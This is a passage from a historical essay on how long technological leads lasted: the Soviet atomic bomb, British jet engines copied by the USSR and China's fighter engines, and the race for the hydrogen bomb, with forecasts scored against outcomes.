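After the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists and former intelligence officers argued over who deserved credit for the first bomb, and both sides had reputations to defend. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that the spies were responsible for it. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), which reports a lecture by the same two men, cites Soviet research in nuclear physics from before 1941. The scientists' argument doesn't conflict with the evidence on Fuchs, since only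 people who already understood the physics could have made much use of his reports.

### The Smyth Report and proof of feasibility

The American government published some of the information the Soviets needed. On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data (2017) that President Truman personally approved its release.

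Quist's *Security Classification of Information* sets out the rules for what Smyth could include in his report. Whether a fact could be included depended on whether it was important for understanding the project, whether competent scientists already knew or could guess it, and whether it had any real bearing on making bombs. One test was whether 15 people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The rules excluded anything about how the bomb was built. The report also left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were harder than the physics, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

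The Smyth Report did disclose which methods of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how. Groves thought rivals could easily learn this from newspapers anyway. Critics at the time replied that this outline was the valuable part, because a country that followed it would discover the details along the way.

The Soviets certainly read the Smyth Report closely. Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the original in 1948. The Americans had deleted a sentence from the second edition about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped their plutonium reactors. The Russian translation followed the second edition but included the deleted sentence. Trying to withdraw the sentence may have drawn attention to it. A reader of the blog later found that the British edition had kept it.

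The report also helped with practical work. Oleynikov writes that Nikolaus Riehl, the German in charge of uranium metal at Elektrostal, learned of a much faster purification method from the Russian translation. The rules had kept most of the chemistry out of the report, but a hint was enough for specialists, and Riehl's team had the method ready by June 1946.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone that an atomic bomb would work, without the need for a spy or a book. This proof of feasibility mattered at least as much to the politicians as to the physicists. A Soviet intelligence officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly recalled Beria's fear that the early reports were meant to lure the country into huge spending on work "which had no future". After August 1945 nobody could believe the work had no future. In Germany, by contrast, the physicist Werner Heisenberg asked the armaments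 minister for so little money in 1942 that the minister decided the scientists weren't serious.

The American success also showed the Soviets that some technical approaches were not dead ends. Most importantly, they knew that plutonium would work in a bomb. When their production reactor failed, they could assume it could be repaired, because American reactors had already made enough plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. They learned which methods were worth trying from stolen reports and Smyth's book.

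Relying on proven methods did not always lead Soviet scientists to the best ones. They first worked on centrifuges to enrich uranium, but switched to gaseous diffusion after Kurchatov read the intelligence on the American project. The diffusion plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. German and Soviet scientists resumed the centrifuge work after the war, and it later influenced enrichment plants in Europe and Japan.

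Steury calls the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work "incalculable". Nobody can measure it, because we can't observe how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Hiroshima.

### Where the uranium came from

When Stalin signed his decree in August 1945, his officials did not know where they would get the uranium. In May, Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, but its first two reactors would need about 200 tons of uranium.

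Captured German stocks made up most of the uranium shortfall. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Berlin to look for uranium that a German company had hidden. They learned that it was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the physicists tried nine before they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery. Another team found almost 100 tons at a plant in Oranienburg, and Kurchatov counted 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany in all. Holloway says that the Americans had removed 1,000 tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

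Khariton later said Kurchatov believed the German uranium had saved a year. Soviet mining records make this believable. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) finds that by the end of 1946 domestic mines had produced less than half of what the small experimental reactor needed. The main mining enterprise, in Central Asia, dug up 18,000 tons of ore that year and got 7 tons of uranium from it.

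Soviet ore averaged between 0.05 and 0.07 percent uranium in 1946, according to Ichikawa's records, far less than the 1 or 2 percent that Steury gives. Ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia was roughly twice as rich. The Soviets signed an agreement with the Czechoslovak government in November 1945 for the old mines at Joachimsthal, and in 1946 they found large deposits on the German side of the same mountains. Of the 100.8 tons of uranium they obtained in 1946, 62 came from abroad. Until 1950, imports were sometimes three or four times domestic production.

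Meanwhile the government sent out 90 parties of prospectors in 1945 and 245 by the start of 1947. They found new deposits in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, which Ichikawa credits with making the uranium supply reliable by 1949. The Soviet Union had already searched for radioactive minerals for decades. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) traces the nuclear project's origins to a Central Asian radium mine discovered at the end of the nineteenth century.

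The uranium shortage delayed the programme but did not stop it, because the captured uranium was enough to start both reactors and the new mines had until 1949 to meet the programme's needs.

In January 1947 the Soviets estimated their known uranium reserves at about 1,400 tons. The CIA's June figure of 2,200 tons may have included Eastern Europe, but it was not obviously too low, so the agency erred mainly in what it inferred from the shortage.

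### Stalin's priority, prisoners and German specialists

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated the European part of the country, yet the bomb was "Problem Number One" in internal documents. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, according to official figures cited by Holloway. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

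These figures come from two years after the test, so they overstate what the first bomb required. According to Ichikawa, the directorate that ran the project had about 42,000 employees in April 1947 and 55,000 at the end of 1948. These counts probably leave out many builders and foreign miners, but the workforce behind the first bomb must still have been far smaller than 600,000.

Prisoners from the labour camps did much of the manual work. They helped build the mining enterprise in Central Asia and worked in the mines, some in the hope of an amnesty. In East Germany, the mine managers put output ahead of working conditions. A Soviet doctor who visited in 1957 reported that 80 percent of the miners' silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, had begun in 1949–1951. Gordin points out that Stalin could also squeeze the civilian economy without facing unrest at home and seize factories abroad.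 Force helped extract ore, but it could not supply instruments that Soviet industry didn't make.

The Soviets took many of those instruments from Germany. For nearly five years after the war, almost all the project's electronic components were German, according to Oleynikov. The control board at the test site contained 200 relays from a factory that had made parts for the V-2 rocket.

Several hundred German specialists worked in the Soviet Union, but they contributed less to the first bomb than one might expect from their number. Most of the leading groups studied uranium enrichment, and the bomb of 1949 used plutonium. Beria had asked the physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build the bomb, but he feared he would never see Germany again if he did, and persuaded Beria to assign him to enrichment instead. In July 1949 the CIA treated the Soviet heavy-water effort as its best evidence about the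 bomb program, but the heavy-water plant that the chemist Max Volmer designed opened only in 1952 and never ran well.

Riehl's group was the exception. With only 14 German specialists, it turned the captured oxide into the metal that the reactors needed. Riehl was the only German to become a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour, for his work on the 1949 bomb.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources of all kinds saved the Soviet Union up to five years. He seems to rely partly on an American estimate that the Soviets would otherwise have needed ten, which is weak evidence because such estimates proved unreliable. Kurchatov estimated that the German uranium alone saved one year. That figure comes from Khariton's recollection, but Kurchatov was well placed to make the estimate because he knew what was delaying his reactors.

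### A Soviet bomb without spies

According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. If so, espionage saved between 1.3 and 3.3 years. Holloway's reasons are that Soviet physicists were already well advanced in 1941 and later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. In the 2018 interview, he said only that the work would have gone more slowly, and gave no date.

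The second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, offers some support for the earlier date, because the Soviets had designed that bomb themselves. It is an imperfect guide, since they had delayed their own design to copy the American one first, but had also learned from building and testing the copy.

Larger claims are less convincing. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* describes a biography by a friend of Norwood's that credits her alone with saving five years. A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says espionage let the Soviets build the bomb in a fraction of the time and with a fraction of the manpower. But the Soviets took slightly longer than the Americans to get from a first reactor to a bomb test, and they used an enormous number of people.

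The stolen design may have saved less time than the smaller estimates imply. Khariton's laboratory opened in spring 1946, more than three years before there was enough plutonium for a test. If his physicists could have finished their own design in those three years, the American one did not bring the test forward much, and most of the time saved came from the earlier information about methods and plutonium. If they would have needed until 1951, the design alone saved two years. The evidence doesn't show which is right. The time saved by espionage and the time saved by German uranium also can't simply be added together, because work on the design and the search for uranium went on at the same time.

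How much later the Soviet bomb would have come without espionage also depends on which spies are left out. Kurchatov would still have had his wartime laboratory without Fuchs and the others at Los Alamos, but with no espionage at all from 1941, Stalin might not have set one up before Hiroshima. In either case he would have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima, and he would still have had the physicists, the Smyth Report and the German uranium, so an eventual Soviet bomb was close to certain. The dates 1951 and 1952 are a historian's informed judgment and could easily be off by a year or two either way.

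Taken at face value, those dates would make some of the American forecasts look much better. The CIA's most probable date in July 1948, mid-1953, would have had a duration ratio of 0.5 to 0.9, instead of 0.23. Groves's 15 to 20 years would still have been at least twice the length of the monopoly. But at the same hearing he also gave the senators a minimum of 5 to 7 years. That range runs from November 1950 to November 1952, almost exactly the period in which Holloway thinks the Soviets could have succeeded on their own.

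## Jet engines: a British lead quickly copied and a slow Chinese catch-up, 1946–2026

Britain never had a monopoly on jet engines, because the United States and Germany also built them, but it led the Soviet Union, and officials tried to measure that lead. Rolls-Royce sold the Soviet Union 55 engines with the British government's permission, and the first Soviet copy ran at the end of 1947. China later owned modern Russian engines but still took decades to build reliable fighter engines of its own.

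A jet engine draws in air, squeezes it with a compressor, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. The escaping gas also spins a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust, so designers run the turbine as hot as its blades can withstand. In the Rolls-Royce Derwent V, the gas reached 849°C in front of a turbine spinning at up to 15,000 revolutions a minute (Placha Hetman, 2020, *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*). Metal under that load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and a blade that stretches too far wrecks the turbine. A modern turbine works in gas hotter than the melting point of most metals, which *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) compares to stirring hot soup with a spoon made of ice. The parts must also be made precisely. A modern engine can have tens of thousands of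 them, machined to within microns (thousandths of a millimetre), according to the same paper.

### The British forecasts of 1946

Britain came out of the war deep in debt, and Clement Attlee's government offered to sell any Royal Air Force aircraft to any country that could pay. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Air Ministry said Rolls-Royce was "confident" of keeping "several steps ahead" of any customer. Then, in spring 1946, the Soviet Union asked for the firm's Nene and Derwent engines. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting, and he warned Attlee that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years.

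The Rolls-Royce forecast has no date, so it has no duration ratio. The firm was already working on much more powerful engines, and probably meant that a customer would only copy an old model. Bevin was talking about the first copies, so both forecasts could have been right.

The best-known figure for Britain's lead comes from a 1953 debate in Parliament, where A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister, said that Britain was estimated to have been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in 1946 (Hansard, 1953). He didn't say who had made the estimate, or when. By 1953 Low's party, the Conservatives, was blaming the Labour government that had approved the sale, so his figure deserves less weight than one written down in 1946.

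In July 1946 the Labour government classified the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for months, before giving way to Soviet pressure in the autumn. George Strauss, the minister of supply, points out in Hansard (1948) that the engines themselves were no longer secret, and his deputy explains in Hansard (1948) that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time. In effect, Britain sold the engines without the drawings. Even that surprised the buyers, if The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* is right that Stalin asked, "What fool will sell us his secrets?"

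### Fifty-five engines

Flight International gives 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents in its report of the Commons debate of 23 June 1953 (which actually began at 12.43 the next morning), but 35 is almost certainly a slip. In the official record of the debate, Low says 25 Nenes. Strauss gives the same number in Hansard (1949) and Hansard (1951), and he had earlier put the total at 55, which leaves 25 Nenes once the 30 Derwents are subtracted. Flight's sentence also has "development" where Low said "sale".

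The table combines British and Soviet dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 1946 | Soviet government approves the purchase |
| September 1946 | Britain permits the sale of 10 Nenes |
| December 1946 | Soviet delegation tours British engine factories |
| 15 February 1947 | Soviet government secretly decides to copy the engines |
| March 1947 | Britain permits another 15 Nenes; first 10 Derwents leave for Murmansk |
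| 30 December 1947 | First flight of the MiG-15 fighter |
| 31 December 1947 | First run of the Soviet copy of the Derwent |
| September 1948 | Derwent copy passes a 100-hour state test |
| By October 1949 | MiG-15s in squadrons; Nene copies in quantity production |
| November 1950 | MiG-15s enter combat in Korea |

The MiG-15 prototype that flew in December 1947 probably had an imported Nene, although Placha Hetman writes that its engine was Soviet-built. By the same account, 15 of the Nenes reached Murmansk only that November, and the Soviet copy of the smaller Derwent first ran the day after the flight. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first MiG-15s with Soviet copies of the Nene came 18 months after the first Nenes arrived, which would be mid-1948 or a few months later.

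Bevin's warning that the Soviets would be producing copies in three to five years was quite accurate. If he gave it in mid-1946, the first copies came about two years later, roughly 0.4 to 0.7 times the predicted time. Quantity production came after 3.3 years at most, or 0.7 to 1.1 times the predicted time. The second comparison is probably fairer, because Bevin spoke of the Soviets "producing" copies.

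Copying the engines was harder than these dates suggest. Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy developed in Britain for jet engines in 1940. The Soviet delegation had praised it in its report, but Soviet factories had to use a different alloy, which stretched much faster under heat and load. Placha Hetman describes the results in the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent. The makers rejected more than 30 percent of the turbine blade castings. In service the blades stretched until they damaged the turbine, and engines rarely lasted the 100 hours they were meant to run between overhauls. The copy gave 11 percent less thrust than the original and burned about a third more fuel for the same thrust.

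The Soviets put up with this because the German-designed engines in their earlier jets were weaker and wore out quickly. They built 859 RD-500s by 1950, then switched to the VK-1, an enlarged Nene with 19 percent more thrust than the British engine. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was "superior to any jet engine we have today".

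By then American pilots had met the MiG-15 in Korea. It was about 100 miles per hour faster in level flight than the F-80C, an early American jet, and only the newer F-86 could match it. Hansard (1951) records an air minister telling the Commons that captured engine parts were copies of the Nene. This contradicts a story, repeated by Placha Hetman, that the copying came to light in 1958, when a Rolls-Royce director looked over a MiG-15 in Beijing.

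### How much the sale mattered

Duncan Sandys, the Conservative minister of supply, said in Hansard (1953) that the sale cut Britain's lead by about two years and handed the Soviets two years' development work "on a plate". Two months later, Low said that the five-year lead of 1946 had shrunk to three years or less by 1949. Sandys's two-year figure looks like the difference between those two leads. If so, it is only as reliable as the five-year estimate, and it includes everything the Soviets gained on Britain in those three years, whether or not the sale caused it.

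Labour members replied that the sale had done no harm. One said in 1951 that the Ministry of Supply's own experts thought the Soviets could not have learned anything new from the engines. This is hard to believe, because the Soviets copied the engines almost exactly. George Wigg, who opened the 1953 debate, argued more convincingly that the Soviets had captured German jet designs and might have done well with those instead.

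The German engines used axial compressors, which push air straight through rows of spinning blades. The Nene's centrifugal compressor flings air outwards, which is less efficient. A team of German engineers in the Soviet Union had one axial engine, the BMW 003, ready for mass production by early 1947, according to the CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR*. Their next engine, the Jumo 012, reached as much as 3,300 kilograms of thrust in its official test, nearly 50% more than the Nene. Low answered that the Soviets had an airframe waiting and chose the Nene for it: "Otherwise, why did they use it?" Their choice is good evidence that the Nene was the best engine they could get in 1948, but it is little help in estimating how long they would have waited for another.

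A second dispute over exports gives a rough upper limit. On 3 May 1952 the De Havilland Comet began the world's first jet airline service, and De Havilland planned to sell airlines around the world a later version powered by the Rolls-Royce Avon, an axial engine. American officials objected because the Soviets had copied the American B-29 bomber in three years and then the Nene. They feared that the Soviets might steal an Avon from a badly guarded airport and use the technology to give their bombers the range to strike the United States and return.

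British ministers offered safeguards. No Comet could fly over communist territory, British technicians would do scheduled maintenance for each engine's first 18 months, and airlines abroad would keep spare engines in buildings that the British owned and supervised. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the key to someone at the embassy, but decided this was excessive.

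The safeguards did not satisfy the US government, which argued that American help with the Avon gave it a say under a 1949 agreement. Its motives were partly commercial. John Elliott, an American diplomat handling the dispute, admitted to the British ambassador that his side was under pressure from its own aircraft industry, which had yet to fly a jet airliner. *The Surly Bonds* (2005), a history of these disputes, concludes that disagreements over strategic technology seriously held back aircraft manufacturers, especially British ones.

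In 1954 Britain decided to go ahead with the exports anyway, but metal fatigue stopped them. Comets had been breaking up in flight, and after the third accident the Air Ministry grounded the fleet. Britain lost its lead in jet airliners during the years it took to fix the problem, and espionage played no part in the loss.

On May Day 1954, large jet bombers flew over Red Square. British and American agents in the crowd filmed them, and the film showed four axial engines on each, apparently far more powerful than the Comet's Avon. The Soviets had built these engines without an Avon to copy. Rolls-Royce's forecast of staying several steps ahead had failed within eight years, at least on thrust. The Americans had been trying to protect the Avon, but the Soviets no longer needed it.

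The May Day bombers also suggest that the Nene sale saved the Soviets less than five years. The Soviets had Nene copies in quantity production by October 1949 and much stronger engines of their own four and a half years later. Five years is not a strict upper limit, because building the Nene surely taught Soviet engineers lessons they used later, and a bomber's engine may be too big for a fighter. Still, two years is a believable figure, and those two years mattered a great deal, because a MiG-15 that reached its squadrons in October 1951 would have missed the first 15 months of the Korean War.

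### China's fighter engines

China also copied engines of the 1940s, making its own version of the RD-500, which was itself a copy of the Derwent. It had much more trouble with later engines. It acquired the British Spey but struggled to absorb the technology, and it relied on Russian imports, chiefly the AL-31, for its modern fighters.

China developed the WS-10 to replace the AL-31. It is a turbofan, which sends some of its air around the hot core instead of through it. Its specifications matched those of the F100 and F110, the engines of the American F-15 and F-16. According to press reports, a version was in series production in November 2010. American squadrons were already flying the F100 in 1979, so China was at least 31 years behind, and its engine was not yet reliable. In its 2011 annual report, quoted in Design World, Xi'an Aero-Engine, one of the main manufacturers, called engines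 a "bottleneck" for China's whole aviation industry.

Collins and Erickson made two forecasts in June 2011, both assuming no major setbacks. They expected China to produce reasonably dependable fighter engines in sufficient numbers within about two to three years, and to consistently mass-produce top-class engines for a fifth-generation fighter, the generation of the American F-22, within five to ten. The Russian manufacturer NPO Saturn, however, expected to remain the main engine supplier for two other Chinese fighters, the J-10 and FC-1, through 2019.

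The forecast of dependable engines was too short, judged by when China put its own engine in its newest fighter. Early production models of the J-20 stealth fighter had Russian engines. Janes reports that aircraft with the WS-10C, an improved WS-10, began appearing at the factory around September 2019. That was 8.2 years after the forecast, or 2.7 to 4.1 times as long as predicted. Saturn's prediction was about other aircraft, and the company had a commercial interest in it, but its date fits the J-20's changeover well.

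Carrier fighters took longer. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the military researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue that modern weapons have become very hard to imitate, said the J-15 lacked the power to take off from a carrier's short ramp without leaving behind half its fuel or half its missiles. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* reported that all of China's main front-line combat types had domestic engines by 2024. In December 2026, Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* reported that China was about to exhibit the J-15T, a newer version of the carrier fighter, with Chinese engines in place of the Russian ones.

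The forecast for a fifth-generation engine depends on the WS-15, which China began developing in the 1990s. Prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, compared with about 35,000 for the F-22's F119 and 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest WS-10s. A J-20 reportedly flew with one WS-15 in 2022 and another with two in June 2023. In early 2026, a picture appeared of a J-20A, the upgraded model, with WS-15 nozzles and the yellow primer of a newly built aircraft. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes the picture as a sign of production rather than testing.

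Yet on 4 December 2026 the J-20As rehearsing for the Zhuhai air show still had WS-10-family engines. Newdick (2026) writes in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the WS-15. The J-20As may still use the WS-10 because the new engine has problems, or because the air force finds the latest WS-10s good enough.

By then 15.4 years had passed since the forecast of five to ten years, so the duration ratio is at least 1.5 against the upper end and 3.1 against the lower. If mass production did quietly begin during 2026, the figures hardly change. The WS-10C already powers a fifth-generation fighter, and if it counts, the forecast was right, but it probably falls short of what the forecasters meant. *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentator on Chinese state television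 who says that the domestic engines let the J-20 sustain supersonic flight, but the WS-15's main purpose is to let the J-20 do this without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust.

The F-22 entered service in 2005, so China is about 21 years behind, and possibly more, in fielding an engine of that class. In *Buy, Build, or Steal*, Saunders and Wiseman (2011) estimated that China was about two decades behind in developing and producing fighter aircraft and similar systems. By this measure, the gap has not obviously closed since.

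### Why owning samples helped less

Wigg told the Commons in 1953 that the engineers he had consulted all agreed the real secret was the "know-how", which a buyer could not get even by owning the engine. They were wrong about the Nene, which Soviet factories were already improving, but their argument fits modern engines much better.

Engineers can examine a finished blade to learn its shape and composition, but not how the maker cast it or how many attempts failed. This tacit knowledge, gained by doing the work, also mattered in 1947, as the rejected RD-500 castings show. But a bad copy was still useful then, because an engine that seldom lasted 100 hours could equip a first-class fighter in 1949. The AL-31F that China imported ran for 900 hours, and a Chinese repair plant reportedly extended that to 1,500, so an unreliable WS-10 was worse than the engine China already had.

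Modern engines also have far more parts to get right than the Nene, which had a single turbine stage and nine combustion chambers. A modern turbofan has 400 to 500 blades, and a factory must make thousands of blades to the same standard. In 2011 Chinese specialists still named turbine casting and forging turbine disks from metal powder as weaknesses. American engineers had published papers on such disks in 1976. Collins and Erickson suspect, however, that the Chinese specialists may have been exaggerating these weaknesses to get more funding.

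Some of the knowledge needed to build a jet engine comes only from flying it. Pratt & Whitney designed the F100 for 1,765 accelerations to full throttle over its life, because it expected long periods at high temperature to cause most of the wear. Pilots used the engine's extra power to manoeuvre harder and put it through 10,360, and its life was more than 30 percent shorter than planned. A rival could hardly have learned this by taking an engine apart, since even the designers could not predict it.

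Shortages of raw materials explain less of China's slow catch-up. In 2011 China made only about half the superalloys it used, but a tenth of that output would have been enough for 1,000 fighter engines a year.

Comparing the two cases is somewhat unfair to China. The Soviets wanted to reproduce the engine they had bought, the Nene. China had Russian engines but wanted something comparable to the F119, so even a perfect copy of the AL-31 would have left it a generation behind. China could also keep buying from Russia while its own engines improved, which probably made the problem less urgent. The Soviets needed thousands of engines for a fighter force, and in 1947 Britain was selling them only 55.

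## The hydrogen bomb: from one country to five, 1949–1968

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started an argument in Washington over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, before the Soviets did. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to make light atoms such as hydrogen fuse, which releases more energy. Historians distinguish the Soviet test of August 1953 from that of November 1955 because the 1953 bomb, though it used fusion, was hard to make much more powerful. The 1955 bomb was of the type the Americans had first tested in 1952, which has no natural limit on its power.

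| Country | Test | Time after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Soviet Union | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |
| Britain | 1957 | 4–5 years |
| China | 1967 | 14–15 years |
| France | 1968 | 15–16 years |

The American lead over the Soviet Union was therefore nine months or three years, depending on whether the device the Soviets tested in 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb. CIA historians, quoted by the Wilson Center, wrote that the Soviet weapon came "a scant nine months" after the American one. Most American weapons scientists preferred the three-year figure. Hans Bethe, who served on the panel that analysed debris from the 1953 test, called the Soviet device "a glorified booster", meaning an atomic bomb with some help from fusion. His colleague J. Carson Mark disagreed and saw no reason not to call it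 a hydrogen bomb.

In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) quote both men and trace the disagreement partly to politics. If the Soviets were close behind, or even ahead, Oppenheimer and others who had opposed the hydrogen bomb seemed to have wasted an American lead.

The Soviets were arguably first if the milestone is a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The American device of 1952 exploded with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), but it weighed some 80 tons and was never meant to be a weapon. The Soviet bomb of 1953 yielded 0.4 megatons but weighed only about 4.5 tons. The Americans first tested a hydrogen bomb that they could readily adapt for aircraft on 1 March 1954. That bomb, code-named Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, and the Soviets took almost 21 more months to test one of the same type.

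Herbert York, a physicist who once directed the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that in November 1952 the United States had also tested a 0.5-megaton bomb that used no fusion. He judged that the Soviet test of 1953 matched but did not surpass what the Americans could already do with a single ordinary atomic bomb.

### The forecasts of 1949

In May 1945 Oppenheimer told officials that a hydrogen bomb would take at least three years, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate. The project had low priority from then until the Soviet atomic test. By October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee of nine scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons. All eight members who attended that month's meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb.

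The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted American effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of the eight members added that it was "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". Taken literally, this is a weak prediction, because it would be true even if the Soviets had a 90% chance of succeeding in that time.

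Senator McMahon treated it as a forecast. In a letter that November, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he complained that opponents of the bomb thought a Soviet one "may well be a decade away, if not longer". Some of them, he wrote, had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb and were now ignoring their own logic. He had a point, because James Conant, who wrote the passage about a decade, had in 1944 expected a Soviet atomic bomb within three or four years. But the Americans had shown in 1945 that an atomic bomb worked, while nobody had shown by 1949 that a hydrogen bomb would. Conant and his five colleagues wanted to avoid providing that proof.

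The table gives the dated forecasts of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, with a duration ratio for each Soviet test.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Ratio to August 1953 | Ratio to November 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 1949 | Six General Advisory Committee members | Not certain within 10 years | 0.38, if read as 10 years | 0.61, if read as 10 years |
| 9 November 1949 | Atomic Energy Commission | Probably about as long as the United States, which would need at least 3 years | 1.25 | 2.0 |
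| November 1949 | McMahon | Possibly within 2–3 years, or less | 1.2–1.9 or more | 2.0–3.0 or more |
| 25 November 1949 | Strauss | Possibly under 2 years | At least 1.9 | At least 3.0 |
| 9 June 1953 | CIA | Full-scale device very unlikely before mid-1954 | 0.17 | 2.3 |

David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed building the bomb but sent Truman the commission's estimate in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). His fellow commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted to build the bomb as fast as possible. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss reasoned that the work might take about two years, so a Soviet project "started some years ago may be well along to completion". He had no evidence of when the Soviets had started or how much effort they had made.

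Most American forecasts had put the Soviet atomic bomb too late, but the warnings of McMahon and Strauss put the Soviet hydrogen bomb too early, even if the 1953 test counts as one. They may have overcorrected. McMahon reminded Truman that intelligence had just missed the date of the Soviet atomic bomb by three years, and he wanted to avoid repeating that mistake. Both men also wrote only that the Soviets "may" succeed this soon, so a later date does not strictly refute them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development of the Thermonuclear Weapon* (1949) avoided the question of timing by calling it "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the bomb, an argument that applies whatever the date.

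Galison and Bernstein show that many scientists had no settled policy on the hydrogen bomb, so it is not safe to assume that each side in the debate chose the forecast that suited its policy. Oppenheimer favoured work on the bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it from 1947, and opposed it again after the Soviet test.

### Right dates for the wrong bomb

The forecasts of the American bomb look more accurate. The first test came eight days before the commission's minimum of three years had passed. McMahon expected success in early 1952 and Strauss in about two years, so both were less than a year too early. The General Advisory Committee's figure of five years was too long, but the committee had given it as a limit, and the bomb came within it.

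But all of them were thinking of a design that did not work. The physicist Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, had pursued it since 1942. In 1950, after Truman had ordered work on the bomb, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the design was almost hopeless. Bethe recalls in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that Teller was desperate by the end of that year. In spring 1951, Ulam and Teller had a new idea. It surprised Bethe about as much as the discovery of nuclear fission had surprised physicists in 1939, and he warned that it would be "folly" to count on such miracles.

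The forecasters of 1949 therefore deserve less credit than their ratios suggest. Without the idea of 1951, the hydrogen bomb could have come much later, and McMahon and Strauss would have overestimated American scientists, whereas Groves had underestimated Soviet ones. Bethe wrote his account in 1954 to answer a book that accused the Los Alamos laboratory of stalling, so he had reason to stress how unexpected the idea was.

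### Warnings without dates, and a CIA estimate

Between 1950 and 1952, officials often warned that the Soviets might be level with the United States or ahead, but they did not say when the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb, so their warnings cannot be scored as a ratio. According to WordDisk's *Herbert Loper*, two Army officers who assessed the damage done by the spy Klaus Fuchs reported that the Soviets might already have developed a hydrogen bomb. Before the first American test, acting secretary of defense William Foster wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the United States had to assume the Soviets "may be as far along as we are". He was too pessimistic, at least about the type of bomb the Americans were building, because the Soviets had not yet thought of its central idea.

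The CIA's *NIE-65*, an estimate of Soviet capabilities approved on 9 June 1953, reported no evidence that the Soviets were developing hydrogen bombs. On 8 August, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviets tested one four days later, 64 days after the estimate was approved.

The rest of the estimate is harder to judge. The analysts thought the Soviets might test fusion reactions by mid-1953 using what Fuchs had told them, but were very unlikely to test a full-scale device on that basis before mid-1954. They also saw a possibility that independent Soviet research would lead to a test by mid-1954. The August 1953 test came from independent work, so the analysts could claim to have allowed for it. They could also claim to have been right about the full-scale test, which came in 1955.

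One weakness of the estimate is that it allowed for nearly every outcome without indicating which was most likely. The clearest failure was that the CIA could find only basic research that might be related to the hydrogen bomb, although the Soviets had been working on one since the 1940s.

### How much Fuchs gave away

Nobody seriously disputes that the 1953 bomb was a Soviet invention, but people do dispute the origin of the 1955 bomb, which relied on much the same idea as Teller and Ulam's. Its designers called this the Third Idea and worked it out in the first half of 1954, about three years after the Americans.

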